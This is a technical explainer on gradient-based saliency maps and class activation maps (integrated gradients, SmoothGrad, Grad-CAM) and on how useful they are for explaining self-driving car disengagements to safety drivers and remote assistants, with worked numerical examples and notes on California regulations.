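# Saliency and class activation maps for explaining self-driving disengagements to human operators

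## Disengagements, operators and what a heat map can tell them

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel of an image by its influence on a chosen output of a neural network. A class activation map is a coarser heat map, made from a weighted sum of the grids of numbers that the network computes on its way to that output. Researchers devised both to inspect image-recognition networks. Some researchers have proposed showing these maps to the operator of a self-driving car, the person responsible for stepping in when automated driving fails. The operator may be the driver of a private car, the safety driver of a test vehicle, or a remote assistant. Supporters argue that an operator who can see which part of the camera image influenced the car's behaviour might work out more quickly what went wrong.

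These maps are easy to confuse with object highlighting, the boxes and coloured shapes that a display draws over detected cars or pedestrians. Highlighting shows what the system detected, but not whether a detected object affected the steering or the brakes. Several experiments described as studies of "saliency" tested highlighting instead.

### What counts as a disengagement

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends because the system hands back control or stops, or because a human takes over. For years, California's legal definition was narrower. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing on public roads to report every deactivation of the autonomous mode that occurred because a failure of the technology was detected, because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle",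 or, in a driverless car, because the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Companies also had to state who or what started each disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and describe the cause in plain language.

Companies no longer have to file disengagement reports in California, under new rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The DMV argued in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The text of the old rule was narrower than this suggests, covering only failures, and takeovers that safety required. But it left each company to judge what safety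 required, and two companies could easily have judged the same event differently.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the old report with three kinds of incident report. Companies that test with a safety driver report each takeover in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies that test without one report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a travel lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Both report hard braking. The reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a regulatory notice, gives the effective date as 28 April, so the duties have applied since 26 August 2026. If a safety driver takes over out of caution, with no malfunction, the takeover no longer appears in the failure reports. It is still a disengagement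 in the ordinary sense, and one that an operator might want explained.

### Four situations and the time each one leaves

Suppose an automated car is travelling in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a row of cones closes the lane ahead. Temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones, a worker stands behind the cones, and a lorry is slowing in the next lane. The car brakes and hands over control.

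The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists road construction first among its examples of an "unplanned event". The regulation governs automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In 2026, the California DMV barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

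The roadworks can end automated driving in several ways, and the operator's task differs in each.

In the most orderly kind of disengagement, the car issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the UN regulation), an alert that asks the driver to resume control. Because the driver may have been busy with something else, the regulation requires the car to shut off any on-board display in use for other activities as soon as the request begins. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls this person a "fallback-ready user", meaning someone in the driver's seat who is able to drive and receptive to a request to intervene. The driver has to find out why the alert sounded, choose between braking and changing lane, and check that the chosen path is clear. The system remains responsible for the driving while the request is active, and if the driver doesn't respond,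 it performs a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as coming to a stop. The driver still has little time, because at 130 km/h the car covers about 36 metres every second, or 72 metres in the two seconds it might take to read a display.

Some handovers leave almost no time to react. The California State Assembly paper recounts that in October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle struck a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down.

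The driver can also start a takeover. California expects a test driver to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system throughout, and to be able to take over at any moment. At the roadworks, this driver gets no alert but notices that the car is not slowing as it should, and brakes. The driver has to judge, on incomplete evidence, whether the car is about to make a mistake, and has only from the first sign of trouble until the car reaches the cones to do so. An explanation on a screen could hardly help with that judgement unless the driver could absorb it at a glance. It could be more useful afterwards, when the driver or an engineer has to say what the car was doing.

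Silent failures are harder for the operator because the system misses the hazard and gives no alert. The car continues towards the cones as though the lane were open, and the operator has to notice the problem unprompted. If that happens in time, the silent failure ends in a takeover; if not, a collision may come before any disengagement. Drivers who use assistance systems routinely have to watch for such failures. The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, as published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver because such systems "do not completely take over the driving task". A heat map that appears only with an alert is useless in a silent failure. One that stays on permanently could reveal the problem, but the driver would have to look away from the road to see it.

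Finally, the car may stop by itself and pass the problem to someone far away. California defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A remote assistant may then give the car information or a revised goal, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, found that assistants generally provide guidance, approvals or clarifications and leave the driving to the car. Tesla, however, allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At the roadworks, the assistant might have to decide whether the cones close the lane and whether the car may follow the yellow lines across the white ones. The same investigation cites a finding by the US National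 Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

A stopped car gives its assistant more time than a driver has at motorway speed, but the car may be blocking a lane. San Francisco's transportation authority complained in 2023 of unplanned stops that appeared to last from minutes to hours. Staffing also limits the time available. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, which is roughly 43 cars per assistant. In a letter quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, the company wrote that assistants do not passively watch the video feeds and that exchanges "typically last only seconds". An assistant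 asked about the roadworks therefore hasn't seen the road leading up to them. The video also arrives late. The companies that gave Markey's office average figures reported one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500.

Many of these exchanges are not disengagements. Waymo's cars also contact an assistant in ambiguous situations where, according to the company, the system could confidently proceed alone.

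### From camera image to driving decision

Knowing how a driving network turns an image into a decision helps explain what a heat map could add for any of these people. A colour image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid in layers. In the first layer, the computer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products.

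A simple filter might cover three by three pixels and use only their brightness, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. Over plain asphalt, where all nine pixels are equally bright, the weighted sum is 0. Over the left edge of a pale cone, where the brightness is 10 on the dark side and 200 on the bright side, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The grid of these sums is a feature map, and its large values mark where the filter's pattern occurs. Most networks then set the negative values to zero.

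The next layer applies new filters to the feature maps of the first, so its own feature maps can respond to combinations of edges, such as stripes. Later layers respond to larger arrangements, including cone-like shapes. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over many examples until the network's output is close to the desired one. Feature maps usually shrink along the way. For example, a network that halves the width and height five times reduces an image of 640 by 320 pixels to a grid of 20 by 10, in which each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Class activation maps are coarse for this reason. The last layers convert the features into the output, which also consists of numbers, such as a score for "cone" at some position or a steering angle.

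The design of the car determines what those numbers control. In a modular system, a perception network produces a list of objects and lane lines, a planner uses the list to choose a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. A heat map computed from the perception network can explain why "cone" entered the list but not why the planner braked, because the planner worked from the list and is often ordinary program code, which these methods cannot trace back to pixels. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns the image into a steering angle, a speed or a path, so a heat map can connect that output directly to the pixels. Designs can also mix the two, and a heat map from a mixed system explains only the part it was computed from.

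With either design, the camera network may have had nothing to do with the disengagement. In the Pony.ai shutdown, according to the federal investigation that the California State Assembly paper describes, a diagnostic function could misread a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location, and the system turned itself off. No region of the camera image caused the shutdown, but a heat map of the last frame before the crash would still have had bright patches, and an operator could have mistaken them for the cause.

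### Three questions about one handover

An operator at the roadworks could ask what the system detected, what caused its output, and why it gave up control. The answers may be largely unrelated.

Object highlighting uses boxes to show the operator which objects the system detected, here the cones, the worker and the lorry. A missing box around the worker would be alarming. But if the car braked because of the lorry, the boxes wouldn't show that, because the lorry's box would look the same as the worker's.

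Explaining the output means linking some part of the scene to the braking. California now requires a crude version of this in its hard-braking report. The requirement applies when a test vehicle in autonomous mode, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses 3 metres per second or more. The company must then state the type of object that the system "perceived to trigger the braking action", and one permitted answer is "no recognized object". A saliency map computed from an end-to-end network could go further, because it can mark regions for which the system has no object label, such as a shadow or a patch of fresh tarmac.

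The handover may also have had a different cause. The crossing lines may have pushed an uncertainty value above a limit. Perhaps the designers never intended the car to drive through roadworks, and a rule ended automated driving as soon as a roadworks sign entered the object list. A sensor may also have happened to fail at that moment.

A map's target score, the single number whose causes the map is supposed to show, determines which of these questions it addresses. (Many of the methods described later start from that number's sensitivity to each pixel.) At the roadworks, a map for the braking command might highlight the lorry, one for the steering angle the yellow lines, one for the "cone" score the cones, and one for the uncertainty value the spot where the yellow and white lines cross. All four maps could be correct for the same image. A driver who saw the braking map beside a takeover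 request would probably conclude that the lorry had caused the handover, when it had caused only the braking. If a rule or a broken sensor ended automated driving, no target score from the camera network gives the reason, and a short text message would serve the driver better.

Even with a well-chosen target score, a bright patch over the cones shows only that those pixels mattered, not whether the network classified them as cones or as pedestrians. In a silent failure, the informative part of the map may be dark. If the steering angle hardly depends on the cones, the map doesn't highlight them, and only an operator who already knows that the cones matter would notice. The map may also be wrong about the network. Researchers distinguish a map's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the network, from its plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to people, and a map can have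 either without the other.

### What the operator needs to understand

Psychologists who study drivers and pilots use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divided it into three levels: noticing what is in the scene, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. At the roadworks, a driver at the first level notices the cones, the worker and the lorry. At the second, the driver understands that the lane is ending and that the car cannot tell which lines to follow. At the third, the driver foresees that the lorry will occupy the gap in the next lane by the time the car reaches the cones, so braking is safer than merging.

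Highlighting is most directly relevant to noticing. A map with the right target score might also help the driver understand the situation, since it concerns the car's behaviour as well as the road. Neither directly helps the driver foresee what will happen, because a heat map traces the causes of an output the network has already computed, and the driver needs to know where the lorry will be in three seconds. They could help only indirectly, by letting the driver understand the present sooner and so have more time to think about the next few seconds.

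Operators also differ in how aware they are of the situation when a disengagement begins. A safety driver who has watched the road all along may have already reached all three levels. A driver who looks up at a takeover request has to start from nothing in a moving car, and a remote assistant has to do so through cameras. California requires a company that applies to run driverless cars to describe what data it sends to its remote assistants and how that data "promotes situational awareness". The California DMV's examples of such data include camera feeds and vehicle speed.

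## Tracing a driving decision back to pixels with gradients

The simplest saliency map rates each pixel by how fast the target score changes when the pixel changes. This rate of change is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel, and the derivatives for all pixels make up the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned the gradient into a heat map for image classifiers, which are networks that assign each image to a class from a fixed list.

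Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at that image. The map displays the magnitudes of these derivatives. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest magnitude.

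### Backpropagation, step by step

A computer finds these derivatives by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the image. The edge of the pale cone at the roadworks is enough to show the procedure. The filter from the earlier example, with column weights of −1, 0 and +1, gave a sum of z = 570 there. Suppose that a toy driving network does only two more things. It passes z through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the usual step that sets negative values to zero, which gives a = 570. It then multiplies a by 0.01 to get a steering angle of 5.7 degrees to the right. With that angle as the target score, the backward pass has three steps:

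1. An increase of 1 in a raises the angle by 0.01 degrees, so the derivative with respect to a is 0.01.
2. Because z is positive, the ReLU transmits small changes in full, and the derivative with respect to z is also 0.01.
3. The filter multiplies each pixel by a weight before adding it to z. The derivative is therefore +0.01 for each of the three bright pixels on the right, 0 for the middle column and −0.01 for each of the three dark pixels on the left.

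Brightening one right-hand pixel from 200 to 201 raises z to 571 and the angle to 5.71, which confirms the result. The map shows only magnitudes, so both sides of the edge look equally bright.

At the cone's other edge, where the brightness falls from 200 back to 10, the same filter gives −570 and the ReLU outputs 0. A small change in the pixels leaves the output at 0, so the filter adds nothing to their derivatives here. In a real network, each pixel affects the output through many filters and layers, and backpropagation adds up the contributions from all these paths. Some networks have max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so backpropagation passes the derivative only to the cell that supplied that value. Computing the whole map takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels the image has.

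### A tiny change and a missing cone

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the gradient as the difference that "a tiny change in each pixel" would make to the score. Removing a cone is a large change to many pixels at once, so a bright patch over the cone doesn't establish that the car would have steered differently without it. A driver who sees the patch will probably draw that conclusion anyway.

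In the toy network, the gradient's prediction happens to match the effect of removing the cone. Repainting the three bright pixels to match the asphalt lowers each by 190. The gradient predicts a drop of 3 × 190 × 0.01 = 5.7 degrees, and the angle does fall from 5.7 to 0. But suppose the network limits the steering angle to 5 degrees. The output is now 5, and changing a pixel by one level leaves it at 5, so the gradient is zero along the whole edge, although removing the cone would still take the angle from 5 to 0.

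Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduced it to a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output f(x) rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 and would have been 0 if x had been 0. In a car, x might be the strength of the evidence for a stationary lorry, and f the braking command. Once the brakes are fully on, the plain gradient map can be dark over the lorry that caused the braking.

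### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. It compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, calculates the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the total change in that pixel:

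IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the target score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. For the one-input network with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that average by the change in x gives 2 × ½ = 1, which now attributes the full output to x.

The values assigned to the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the image's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. In the toy steering network without the 5-degree limit, a black baseline gives each bright pixel 200 × 0.01 = 2 degrees and each dark pixel 10 × (−0.01) = −0.1 degrees. The total is 6 − 0.3 = 5.7 degrees, the entire steering angle. Nearly all the credit goes to the cone's side of the edge, whereas the plain gradient map made both sides equally bright.

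The computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise adding points if the error is larger. A highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points.

The result also depends on the baseline. In the one-input network, x gets a credit of 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5 and zero with a baseline of 1, even though the input and output are the same. Black is a common baseline for images, but a black pixel doesn't differ from it and so always gets zero credit. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. On the road, it would have trouble highlighting black tyres, deep shadows and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

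A black image can also be a poor baseline for a steering angle. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but a steering network may not steer straight ahead when it receives a black image. If it steers 2 degrees to the left for black and 5 degrees to the right at the roadworks, the attribution values add up to 7 degrees and account for the change in steering between the black image and the roadworks. An operator would rather know why the car steers differently at the roadworks than in an open lane, but the car seldom has a picture of the same lane without the cones.

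Any path from the baseline to the image satisfies completeness, but different paths can divide the total differently among the pixels. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes an alternative to the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give corrected sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

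Those conditions are still a matter of choice. Suppose a car's speed is the lower of two limits, one of 1 set by the gap ahead and one of 3 set by visibility. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the gap. Another method, from economics, averages over the orders in which the two inputs could change and splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

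### Cleaner maps and what they cost

Plain gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues offered an explanation: in a network built from ReLUs, the derivative can jump about between images that look identical to a person. They took a photograph, added noise too faint to see, and watched the derivatives for a single pixel change substantially along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a map M for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

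M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)], where each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The maps looked best with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or roughly 25 to 50 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Using more than 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

It is less clear whether the averaged map also describes the network more accurately. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare it with and judged the maps by eye. They acknowledged that the speckles might be accurate, since the network could depend on scattered pixels. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that averaging smooths the gradient. According to that paper, averaging adds terms to the original map that depend on higher-order derivatives and the size of the noise. On either account, the averaged map describes how the network behaves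 on many noisy copies of the frame, while the car drove on the original frame alone.

Each noisy copy needs its own forward and backward pass, as does each point on the path of integrated gradients. In *TuringPAI* (2026), the Foundation Model Team of the Chinese carmaker XPeng reports that the main part of its driving network takes about 70 milliseconds per forward pass on one of the car's chips. Fifty forward passes in a row would take 3.5 seconds, even without the backward passes, and a car at 130 km/h covers about 126 metres in that time. Twenty would take 1.4 seconds, or about 50 metres. Faster hardware could process the copies in parallel, and an engineer studying a recording can wait. For a driver facing a takeover request, though, such a chip can compute only the plain gradient before the situation has changed.

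Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps with a single backward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) let a derivative pass back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive, as in ordinary backpropagation, and the derivative itself is also positive. This removes everything that lowers the score. If the toy network multiplied a by −0.01, so that the cone turned the wheel to the left, the derivative arriving at the ReLU would be negative. Guided backpropagation would block it, and the cone would disappear from the map, even though it alone determined the steering.

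Springenberg and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, it approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is the target. In a trained network, they found that its maps stayed almost the same when they switched the target class, while plain gradient maps changed greatly. A crisp outline of the cone that is much the same for "stop" as for "go" doesn't explain to an operator why the car stopped. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights, check for the same weakness.

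### One camera image, several target scores

Researchers were slow to apply gradient-based maps to driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) found "no notable application" of them in end-to-end driving, although they were popular elsewhere and not especially demanding to compute. Six years later, *TuringPAI* still describes them as "less explored" for driving models that combine vision and language.

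In a small study, *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) used a steering angle as the target score. They trained networks to predict a human driver's steering from video released by the online-education company Udacity. They trained one design three times, altering the training images more heavily each time, and the prediction error rose from 0.09 to 0.10 to 0.19. The first network's map highlighted lane markings, the second's did so with more noise, and the third's was almost blank. Another network, which processed short sequences of frames, also responded to other vehicles and their shadows. But their most accurate network, which had first learned from ordinary photographs, produced maps with regularly spaced blotches that made little sense on a road, and which they suspected were an artefact of the network's design. These are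 impressions from a few example images, but they give reason not to judge a driving network by how sensible its map looks.

Steering also has a direction, which a map of gradient magnitudes doesn't show. In Du and colleagues' data, left turns are negative and right turns positive, but the map gives a line that makes the network steer left the same colour as a cone that makes it steer right. Colouring the plain gradient by sign wouldn't solve this, because the sign shows which way the angle would change if a pixel were brighter. In the toy network, the two sides of a single cone edge have opposite signs. Integrated gradients does give signed contributions to the angle, relative to the baseline. A steering map could help explain a takeover in which the safety driver grabbed the wheel because the car was heading for the cones. If the car issued the takeover request, the map explains only how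 it was steering at the time.

Many newer networks output a **trajectory**, a planned path for the next few seconds. XPeng's network plans 72 points over six seconds from the images of seven cameras. Someone has to reduce these coordinates to one target score, and that choice affects the map. The sideways position after two seconds would highlight whatever influences lane choice, and the distance covered would highlight reasons for braking. XPeng's team applied integrated gradients to the planned trajectory to check that a compressed version of the network still used the same visual evidence as the full one. In one of the two scenes the team published, both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near a crossing. In the other, they highlighted a traffic signal and the rear wheel or tail lights of the vehicle in front. The maps look plausible, but the team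 didn't test them on disengagements or show them to operators.

The target score could also be the distance between the original trajectory and the one the network plans for an altered image. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance because a planner has no class score to explain. The distance doesn't suit the plain gradient, because it is zero, its minimum, for the unaltered image, where the slope of the squared distance is therefore zero for every pixel. Yang and colleagues instead remove whole regions of the image, looking for those that nearly reproduce the trajectory when kept on their own and change it substantially when removed. This comes closer to the driver's question about the missing cone, but it requires many runs of the planner.

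Some networks choose from a list of actions, and the target score can then be the **"stop" class**. Such a network first computes a raw score S for each action and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only "stop" and "go" on the list, the derivative of the probability P of stopping is:

∂P/∂xᵢ = P(1 − P) × (∂S_stop/∂xᵢ − ∂S_go/∂xᵢ)

A map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for stopping with evidence against going, while a map of the raw "stop" score leaves out the evidence against going. Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores because a class's probability can rise merely through lower scores for the other classes. A map of the difference between the two scores might better serve an operator who wonders why the car stopped when it could have gone on. Using the difference also avoids the factor P(1 − P) in the gradient of the probability. At P =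 0.999, this factor is about 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes when the network's confidence is highest. These maps can explain a disengagement in which the decision to stop came from the network itself.

In a modular system, the natural target is a detector's confidence in one object. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) applies SmoothGrad to object detectors and produces a separate map for each detected object, so two adjacent workers would get one map each. Detectors also output a box around each object, and *DExT* (2022) computes one map for the object's class and one for each of the four box coordinates. *ODAM* (2023) found that the position of a box edge tends to depend on the outermost parts of the object, so these maps can differ. If the car braked because it judged a lorry to be closer than it was, the map for the lower edge of the lorry's box could be more informative than the map for the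 class "lorry".

A confidence map doesn't cover the planner, so it explains a disengagement only when the detection, or a drop in its confidence, triggered the handover. Silent failures are harder to explain this way because a worker the detector missed has no box, and so no obvious score to trace. An engineer who knew about the worker could trace the detector's low "person" score at that location back to the pixels.

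For a takeover request that the car issues because it is unsure, an **uncertainty value** looks like the obvious target. A common measure is entropy. If the network gives "stop" a probability p and "go" a probability 1 − p, the entropy is:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the network is certain and peaks at about 0.69 when p = 0.5. Its slope is zero at the peak, so the plain gradient map of the entropy is blank when the network is most uncertain. Integrated gradients can avoid this problem with a suitable baseline. However, the network may be as uncertain about a black image as it is about the roadworks, and with that baseline the values add up to roughly zero.

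*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) starts the path at a reference point with no uncertainty and uses a generative model, a network that produces images, to move from there to the actual image. The method satisfies completeness, so it divides all of the uncertainty among the pixels. It outperformed ordinary integrated gradients on the usual numerical tests for saliency maps. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) first divides the uncertainty among the network's outputs, then traces each output back to the pixels. It can use existing smoothing techniques to deal with noisy or vanishing gradients. At the roadworks, either method might mark the place where the yellow and white lines cross. That would explain the takeover request, provided that the car's software actually compares this uncertainty value with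 a limit.

### When a separate rule or monitor triggers the handover

The decision to hand over control is often made outside the driving network. Tampuu and colleagues describe designs in which a separate safety module detects situations where the driving network is likely to fail and passes control to a person. The driving network turns the camera image into a steering angle y, while the safety module turns the same image into a risk value u and sounds the alert when u exceeds a limit. Backpropagation from y follows only the steps that produced y. If the safety module reacted to glare in the left-hand camera while the steering depended on the yellow lines, a saliency map computed from y would correctly highlight the lines but not the glare.

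If the monitor is itself a neural network, the remedy is to compute the map from its score u. The on/off alert can't serve as the target score because a tiny change in a pixel almost never switches it. Some monitors work on the driving network's internal features, so the backward pass can continue from the monitor through the layers the two networks share. Others, such as ThirdEye, already derive their warnings from heat maps.

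Yang and colleagues object that separate monitors mostly react to dangerous-looking scenes. A planner may handle such a scene well, and it may fail in one that looks harmless. Even a faithful map of u can therefore show what triggered the monitor, but not whether the car was about to make a mistake. A driver who wants to know both would need two maps and the time to compare them.

Gradients can trace less of a driving decision when it depends on a fixed rule. If a rule ended automated driving because the object list contained a roadworks sign, a map of the detector's confidence in the sign can show whether the detector responded to a real sign or to an advertisement, but gradients can't trace the rule itself.

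Developers can make some rules traceable by expressing them as numbers that change smoothly. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) takes a similar approach inside a driving planner. It computes gradients for six rule-related quantities, rescales them because their physical units differ, and trains small additional networks to predict the resulting "rule pressure". Those networks take surrounding road users, lanes and the route as inputs, so the explanation reaches objects and lanes but not pixels. This approach doesn't work for a broken sensor or a software fault like the one in the Pony.ai crash.

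## Class activation maps and VisualBackProp

A class activation map traces the target score back to a convolutional layer, usually the last one, rather than to the pixels. The feature maps in that layer respond to whole patterns such as cones or lane lines, and the class activation map shows where those patterns supported the output.

### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised the method for image classifiers that end in a particular way. After the last convolution, the network replaces each feature map with its average value, a step called global average pooling. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these averages:

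S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of cells in the map, and wₖ is the weight that training gave this feature map for the class. Since the formula contains only sums, their order makes no difference, and the score splits into one contribution per cell:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. The computer enlarges it to the size of the image and colours it.

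The derivation depends on global average pooling. Many networks end in fully connected layers, which give every cell of every feature map its own weights and then recombine the results, so no single weight wₖ belongs to a whole feature map. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers from well-known classifiers and retrained the networks. VGGnet's error rate on ImageNet photographs rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and most of that increase disappeared when they added two convolutional layers.

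Averaging also discards position, which matters more for a car than for a photo classifier. A cone on the left of a feature map and a cone on the right produce the same average, but the car has to steer in opposite directions to avoid them. A network with global average pooling can distinguish the two cases only if its earlier layers have learned different features for them.

### Grad-CAM and a worked example

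Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by calculating the weights from gradients. For a target score y, the method has two steps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The first formula averages the derivatives of y over all the cells of a feature map to give that map a single weight. The second adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing or retraining the network, and it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. If the network ends in global average pooling, αₖ equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the original class activation map, except for the ReLU and a constant factor that doesn't affect the colours.

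Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps, A₁ and A₂, and the target is the score for "stop". A₁ responds to cones and has a weight of 0.5, while A₂ responds to open road and has a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 × A₁ − 0.2 × A₂ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

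The finished map highlights the cones on the left and leaves the right half dark. Yet the open road at the top right counted more strongly against stopping (−0.6) than the cone at the top left did for it (0.5). From the map alone, an operator can't tell whether the right half was irrelevant or a strong reason to drive on.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the error from about 60% to 75%. That is a good reason to use it for finding objects, but an operator who wonders why the car stopped when the lane looked open also needs to see the negative cells that the ReLU removes.

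### Grad-CAM on a steering network

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, derive failure warnings from heat maps of a steering network. They chose SmoothGrad because, "unlike GradCAM", it also works with regression networks, meaning networks that output a quantity and not a class. (They call the results "attention maps", but these are gradient-based saliency maps.)

Grad-CAM can be applied to networks that output a steering angle, as well as to classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues allow the target to be "any differentiable activation", which includes a steering angle, and Zhou and colleagues had already noted that the original class activation mapping method also applies to regression. *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses* (2022) adapts Grad-CAM to a network that predicts a quantity. *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*,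 a thesis on self-driving cars, applies it to six networks whose only output is a steering angle.

*Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows Grad-CAM maps for a driving network's control outputs. The maps highlight the centre of the road, its edge and the vehicle ahead. A map for the same network's traffic-light prediction highlighted a red traffic light but not its red lamp.

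The resulting map is hard to interpret. The network in *ThirdEye* outputs angles from −25 degrees (full left) to +25 degrees (full right), and the ReLU in Grad-CAM keeps only what pushed the angle up, meaning to the right. Suppose a network averages each of the two feature maps in the table and multiplies the averages by 0.5 and −0.2 to get a steering command between −1 and +1. The averages are 0.75 and 1, so the command is 0.375 − 0.2 = 0.175, slightly to the right. If every value in A₂ triples, the command becomes 0.375 − 0.6 = −0.225 and the car steers left. The Grad-CAM map, however, stays the same. It still highlights the left half of the image, which now opposes the turn.

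A method from Selvaraju and colleagues can fix this, although they designed it to find regions whose removal would make a classifier more confident. It reverses the sign of the gradient. For a steering angle, the reversed map shows what pushed the car to the left. In the example, it would be dark on the left and have values of 1.8 and 0.6 on the right. A display could show both maps in different colours.

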